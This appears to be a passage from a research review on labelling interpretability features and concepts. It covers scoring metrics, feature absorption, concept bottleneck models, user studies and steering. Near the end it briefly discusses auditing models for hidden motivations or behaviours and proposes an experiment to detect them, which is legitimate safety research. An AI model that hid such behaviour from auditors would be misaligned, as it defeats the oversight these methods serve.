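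The same thing can happen with much larger samples if the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and the label "bees" covers exactly those 100. "Insects" covers those and 100 others, and "honeybees" covers only 50 of the active texts. The table gives each label's score on several common measures. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the chance that the label fits a random active text better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.

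| Score | "Bees" | "Insects" | "Honeybees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the three labels, because even a label that covered nothing would score 99.9%. Recall and AUC can't rule out a label that is too broad, and precision can't rule out one that is too narrow. Only on F1 and correlation does "bees" score clearly higher than the other two labels.

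In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used two sanity checks to test scores that rate how well a label fits a neuron. They took a correct label and either randomly removed half the cases it covers or added random cases until the number doubled. A reliable score should fall both times. They tried 18 scores on neurons from image and language models. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons. Five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and two others designed for rare cases.

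Adding cases to a label never lowered its recall. A study that shows people a neuron's strongest examples and asks whether the label fits measures only recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. Sun and colleagues used this method to test their "overpriced" neuron and others like it. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed on the mixture of strongest and random examples that OpenAI had used. In a separate test on neurons whose function was known, ordinary correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones better than the other scores did.

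Detection, the test that Paulo and colleagues used for features, has a similar weakness. If half the excerpts activate a feature for bees, the label "insects" would score almost as well as "bees", because few of the other excerpts would mention an insect. The 96.2% AUC for Steerling-8B measures how well activations predict labels, so it has the opposite weakness and barely penalizes labels that are too narrow. A typical Steerling-8B concept applies to about 0.02% of passages. If its variable responded just as strongly to an equal number of unrelated passages, the AUC would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

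Passing both checks doesn't prove that a score is good. Oikarinen and colleagues present them as a minimum requirement, and both checks concern only what activates a neuron.

### Naming a feature by its effect

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when strengthened. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only one of these facts would be misleading.

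Two proposed methods describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the weights of the output layer and lists the 50 tokens whose scores the feature would raise most and the 50 it would lower most. The other holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 short texts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model turns each list into a description. Both methods require much less computation than searching a large corpus for texts that activate the feature.

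The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary labels on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the model being studied continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature strengthened, and then with each of two random features strengthened instead. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

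Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and descriptions of effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both. One exception was the input test for neurons in Llama 3.1, where the best method was a more elaborate input-based one that writes several candidate labels and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

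Even the best combined labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the main representation, and 45–50% of the time for features inside the layers' feed-forward blocks. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, a 66% pass rate means the labels helped for about half of the features. Some failures may not be due to the labels, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test noisy and suspect that features inside the blocks are harder to steer with.

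The input test is also lenient. "Insects" could pass as a label for the bee feature even if only one of the five sentences mentioned a bee. "Honeybees" would pass easily, because every sentence written for it would be about bees. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that any test on generated examples can pass labels that are too narrow.

The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the description of the effect was more general, and for 13% the two had no clear relation. So for these features, knowing what activates a feature is often not enough to predict what it does.

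Descriptions of effects can even help find the inputs that activate a feature. The researchers wrote prompts based on the effects of features that had never been active on a reference collection. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the main representation, but only 9% of those inside the blocks. But the method describes everything in terms of tokens, and a feature that tracks a word's position in a text may not have a natural description of that kind.

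### Exceptions hidden in another feature

Some features look easy to name but don't activate on some cases the name covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace this to the sparsity penalty used to train sparse autoencoders. It happens when one property always implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

Suppose one axis stands for "starts with S" and the other for "the word short", so "sun" is at (1, 0) and "short" is at (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction for each property describes "short" with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. A second dictionary replaces the "short" direction with (0.71, 0.71), which combines both properties. This direction alone describes "short" with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The penalty for "sun" is the same in both dictionaries, and both rebuild the two words exactly. Training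 therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature also contained a small component for the letter S. Turning off this feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed the S component from its direction. Both natural labels were therefore wrong, because "starts with S" covered a word that didn't activate its feature, and "the word short" left out its feature's effect on the first letter.

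The strongest examples of the first feature are all words that start with S, so reading only those would not reveal the S-words it misses. Finding them requires a test on words the label covers, like the one Huang and colleagues ran on neurons. A search for deception could have the same problem, because a general "deception" feature might not activate on a specific kind of deception that has its own feature.

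Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no single feature identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, which is awkward for supporters of discovery, who expect larger dictionaries to be more complete. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes over.

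First letters are convenient for this research because every word has an obvious right answer. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a newer autoencoder that learns hierarchies of features, still uses first letters to measure absorption. It is much harder to measure how often a feature for something like deception has such gaps.

### Concepts detected in the wrong place

The labels in a concept bottleneck model can be inaccurate even though they are set before training. Annotators usually mark only whether a concept is present, not where it is in the image, so the model can learn to predict "grey tail" from anything that tends to accompany a grey tail.

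In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for this in the bird models using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. The maps for wing pattern highlighted the whole bird, and those for leg colour didn't highlight the legs. This happened whether the two parts of the model learned together or separately. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was often important whatever the concept. One map for a dagger-shaped bill highlighted a sensible region, but the model used the same pixels for other concepts too.

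Saliency maps can be misleading, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, so covering part of the image is a better test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered either the part that a concept describes or an unrelated part. The table shows how much the concept's score changed on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
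|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |

A small change in the "tail colour" score when the tail is covered doesn't by itself show that the name is wrong, since a birdwatcher could also guess the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird. Covering an unrelated part had almost the same effect, which is more worrying. Such a score may be right for typical birds but wrong for an unusual one, which is when someone would most want to rely on it. Similarly, a radiologist who sees "fracture" in the explanation will assume that the model detected the break.

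Raman and colleagues also tested the models on drawings of triangles and squares in which each shape was independent of the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. By searching for harmful changes outside the relevant shape, they could still shift a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. These changes were extreme. When they only covered shapes, the ordinary bottleneck responded mainly to the relevant one. Covering it changed the concept's score by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 for an unrelated shape.

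### What training and better annotation can fix

Raman and colleagues tried changing the training method by stopping early, penalising large weights, and training on deliberately altered images, but none of these made the models much more resistant to the harmful changes without reducing accuracy. Concept embeddings made the models more resistant but worsened the results of the covering test on the drawings, where the average change was 0.38 for the relevant shape and 0.36 for an unrelated one.

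Huang, Lai and Yue, whose hummingbird example appeared earlier, added a loss that encourages the network to form separate groups of parts that respond to similar things. They then removed the backgrounds from the bird photographs. In the ordinary model, concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3% and species accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%. With the added loss, concept accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.7% and species accuracy from 68.7% to 40.2%. The improvement is small, and each result comes from a single training run.

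Better data seems to help more. The bird labels describe the species, so they can include parts that a photograph doesn't show. To test the effect of accurate labels, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, created 10,000 images of three playing cards each, with a concept for each of the 52 cards and a poker hand as the answer.

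When the cards appeared in varied combinations, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card. For an ordinary network without concept labels, the share was 30–40%, about what chance would produce with three cards. In another version, the researchers used only 11 cards in six fixed hands. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the data which was which. For most concepts, the model then relied on the wrong cards, although it predicted 99.99% of the concept labels correctly.

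Raman and colleagues also found that when a model was trained on more combinations of concepts, its scores for a concept differed less between images with the same correct label.

The results were weaker on real chest X-rays. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. Even for the best concept, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had marked. Labelling each X-ray individually improved this share for some concepts, such as collapsed lung tissue, but giving every image in a class the same labels worked better for others. The playing-card results show that a bottleneck model can learn to base its concept predictions on the right part of an image, but hospital data rarely have such exact labels or such varied combinations of concepts.

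## Whether labels help people understand and control a model

An accurate label is useful only if its reader can do something with it. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) distinguish transparency from understanding, which depends on the reader's background knowledge. They illustrate the difference with decision trees of different sizes. Every rule in a huge tree is visible, but hardly anyone could follow them all.

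Researchers can measure understanding by giving people the same task with and without the labels. The task might be to predict the model's output, notice its mistakes or change what it does. Labels can help with one of these tasks but not another.

### Adding up the price of an apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model's labels were certainly right, because it was a weighted sum of ordinary facts about each apartment. The New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two facts and another used eight, but their rounded predictions for typical apartments were the same, so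 only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. They guessed its predictions best when they saw the weights of the two-fact model and worst when they saw all eight weights, so seeing the weights helped people predict the model only when there were few of them.

Being able to predict the model's prices more accurately didn't help people make better use of them. People followed the visible two-fact model no more closely than the hidden eight-fact one, even though on typical apartments they would have done better on average by copying the model's price.

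The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them.

The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In a third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people were again worse at correcting the price when they saw the weights, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

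Bad labels can't explain this result, since "bathrooms" meant the number of bathrooms and the weights shown were the ones the model used. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so specialists might do better. But the result shows that a faithful explanation can make people worse at catching errors.

### How many concepts people can check

Concepts are harder to use than the number of bathrooms because people may first have to recognise them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied this with 125 people and a model that classifies photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms. Each person saw ten photographs. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see. Software then added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four possible scenes, and the scene with the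 highest score counted as the person's prediction of the model's answer. A fourth group saw example photographs of each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Share of visible concepts people marked | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
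| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which perfect marking would give the model's answer, so every wrong prediction in the first three rows came from mistakes in people's marking. Even with eight concepts, the people marking them did barely better than those who looked at examples, and took longer.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. Their evidence for this limit is mostly people's stated preferences. When people were offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, even though longer explanations were more often correct. People got worse at recognising concepts as the lists grew, but their predictions of the model's answer hardly changed, and nobody tried the task with more than 32 concepts.

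Still, recent vocabularies are far larger than these numbers. People in the 32-concept group spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept. At that pace, checking all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's named concepts against a single passage would take more than 13 hours. Knab and colleagues say that a set of concepts must be both sufficient for the task and small enough for users to inspect. A general language model's set probably can't be both if users have to inspect all of it.

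Supporters of large vocabularies can argue that people need to understand only the concepts in use at a given position. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named concepts at each position, the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. This is a good argument when someone wants to know why the model chose a particular word, although up to 128 unnamed concepts also contribute. The argument is weaker for a whole page, because the active concepts change from one position to the next, and for sparse autoencoders, since those for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300 active features on an average token.

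A list of active concepts also leaves out any concept that the model should have detected but didn't. A doctor would have to think of "drug interaction" unprompted to notice that it was missing. Small bottleneck models avoid this problem by showing every concept, including the ones they didn't detect.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottleneck models under nearly ideal conditions. Their 705 participants saw only six concepts and chose between two answers. In one study, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest", which the researchers had checked by hand were clearly visible. Each person judged ten cases, and the model got two of them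 wrong. The table shows how often people were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people who had no help, but most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

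The concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Those who could also change the concepts had no significant advantage, and neither group had a significant advantage in the sparrow study.

When people changed a concept, it was usually one the model had got wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They were right about 88% of the birds when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. Changing concepts made no difference to accuracy for emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message creates time pressure.

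About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in that sparrow group to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This comparison favours the concepts, because people who bother to adjust a model may also look harder at the photographs. Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding such people from the email study made no difference, which makes effort a less likely explanation. It remains possible, since looking harder might help more with birds than with emails.

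### Dermatologists

Specialists might find concepts more useful because they already use them at work. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 116 clinicians, who had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified images. The model looked for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two.

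The clinicians first worked alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and the characteristics it had found. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the characteristics raised it to 73.2%, but this second increase was not statistically significant.

The characteristics had a much clearer effect on attitudes. Clinicians' trust in the model's decisions rose by about 18% and confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. When the model was wrong, the share who agreed with it rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this could be due to chance. More trust without more accuracy is a poor result for a diagnostic aid and a reason not to treat users' approval as evidence that an explanation helps them.

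Experts in the study also differed considerably in the labels they chose. When two clinicians explained the same image, their lists of characteristics overlapped by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap between a clinician and the model was 0.27. The model's explanations were therefore about as similar to a clinician's as two clinicians' explanations were to each other, but a typical clinician would still have given different reasons from the model's.

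A later study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well, a difference of less than half an image per doctor. Explanations improved the results of 34 doctors and worsened those of 20.

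The new study used a more accurate model and gave the doctors fewer tasks besides diagnosis. It also showed them only the explanation the model was most confident about, whereas the earlier study showed every characteristic the model predicted. The researchers suspect the longer explanations confused people, which would fit the results on apartment prices.

However, all the doctors first saw the images with only the diagnosis, then with the explanation. Some of the improvement could come from seeing the images twice, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but their evidence for this comes from radiology. The new model also has an extra output layer that was trained partly on images without annotated characteristics, so its diagnoses may depend on more than the characteristics it displays.

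Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound scans. Explanations could reduce both their trust and their performance when the model's reasons didn't match their own way of deciding. These explanations compared scans with typical examples instead of naming concepts, but named concepts could cause the same problem, given how much dermatologists' reasons differ.

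### When people correct the concepts

The large gains from correcting concepts in the knee model came from a simulation that had all the right values. A real user has to notice which values are wrong. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 dermatology specialists a bottleneck model with 22 concepts and asked them to diagnose ten images. Seven specialists changed some concepts. Their changes generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. The specialists who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%.

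One likely reason is that the model weights the concepts differently from a doctor, so correcting the one that matters most to the doctor may barely affect the output. As described earlier, correcting only some of the concepts can even increase a model's error. But 12 people are too few to detect a small benefit. Every specialist also saw the concepts, so the study doesn't show whether seeing them helped.

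Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model, and this time some groups saw no concepts. With an accurate model, people made the best move 84.6% of the time if they saw only its advice and 91.0% if they also saw its concepts, such as the total of their cards. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the improvement from seeing concepts was statistically significant, but people who changed concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Blackjack suits this method very well because the cards completely determine the best move and anyone can check them. Each group had only 13 people.

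In two earlier studies, people controlled a model more successfully. In one, people edited the concepts that a recommendation system used to suggest documents, and its recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. In the other, the relationships between concepts changed after training, and people chose which concepts a classifier should stop using. Their choices worked better than random ones and nearly as well as retraining the model. In both studies, people probably had information that the model lacked, such as what they wanted to read. The dermatologists didn't have this advantage because they worked from the same image as the model.

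### Steering a language model

The obvious way to change what a language model writes is to prompt it, so named features should be compared with prompts and other simple methods. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compared them, and its main finding was that simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Steerling-8B's named concepts also showed no advantage over prompting.

The comparison between supervised methods and sparse autoencoders in *AxBench* isn't entirely even. A language model answers some instructions normally and works a chosen concept into its answers to others. A supervised method can learn a direction from examples like these, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its directions without them, so someone then has to find a feature that fits the concept. If a feature's automatic label is wrong, the test may steer with the wrong feature.

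Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Even when they used only the interpretability parts of the procedure, steering with the selected features was surprisingly good at producing what the labels described. This suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful features and that the earlier method of choosing them was at fault. The result fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that descriptions of a feature's effect on the output predict steering better than ordinary labels do.

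This is a good reply to the claim that features can't steer a model, but it gives up some of the practical appeal of features. A supervised procedure requires someone to choose a concept and provide information about it, and that person could often fine-tune the model or write a prompt instead. Features might still be preferable if they have fewer side effects or are easier to combine, but that would need separate testing.

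Linear probes can also be better detectors than single features. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, for example, no single feature did as well as a probe. Features would have a clearer advantage when there are no labelled examples to fit a probe to, because a dictionary can be built before anyone knows what to look for.

### Finding behaviour that nobody thought to name

That advantage matters a lot for safety. People can only write a prompt or train a probe for something they have already thought of, but someone reading through labelled features might notice something unexpected, as happened with the "internal conflict" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. None of the studies with human participants tested this. They all used a task with a known answer and concepts the researchers had already chosen, and none used a large language model.

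The best-supported uses of labels are modest. A few visible, labelled parts help people predict a simple model's output. About six easily recognised concepts can help people make a difficult yes-or-no decision, though perhaps not much more than seeing the model's answer alone would. People can also use features to steer a language model towards a chosen concept, although simpler methods often work at least as well.

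In the closest test of open-ended discovery, free-text descriptions helped Anthropic's automated auditor find a hidden motivation. The result is encouraging for interpretability in general, but it is little evidence that a labelled basis helps people, because the auditor was a machine and the descriptions were sentences instead of labelled directions.

A more direct experiment would be to train several models, some with a hidden behaviour and some without, and ask people to identify the ones that have it. One group would see the labelled features and another only the models' inputs and outputs. The researchers should count how often each group wrongly clears a model as well as how often it finds the behaviour. People who saw the weights of the apartment model overlooked a mistake that the weights made easy to predict, and a long list of harmless-looking labels could similarly reassure an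 auditor.
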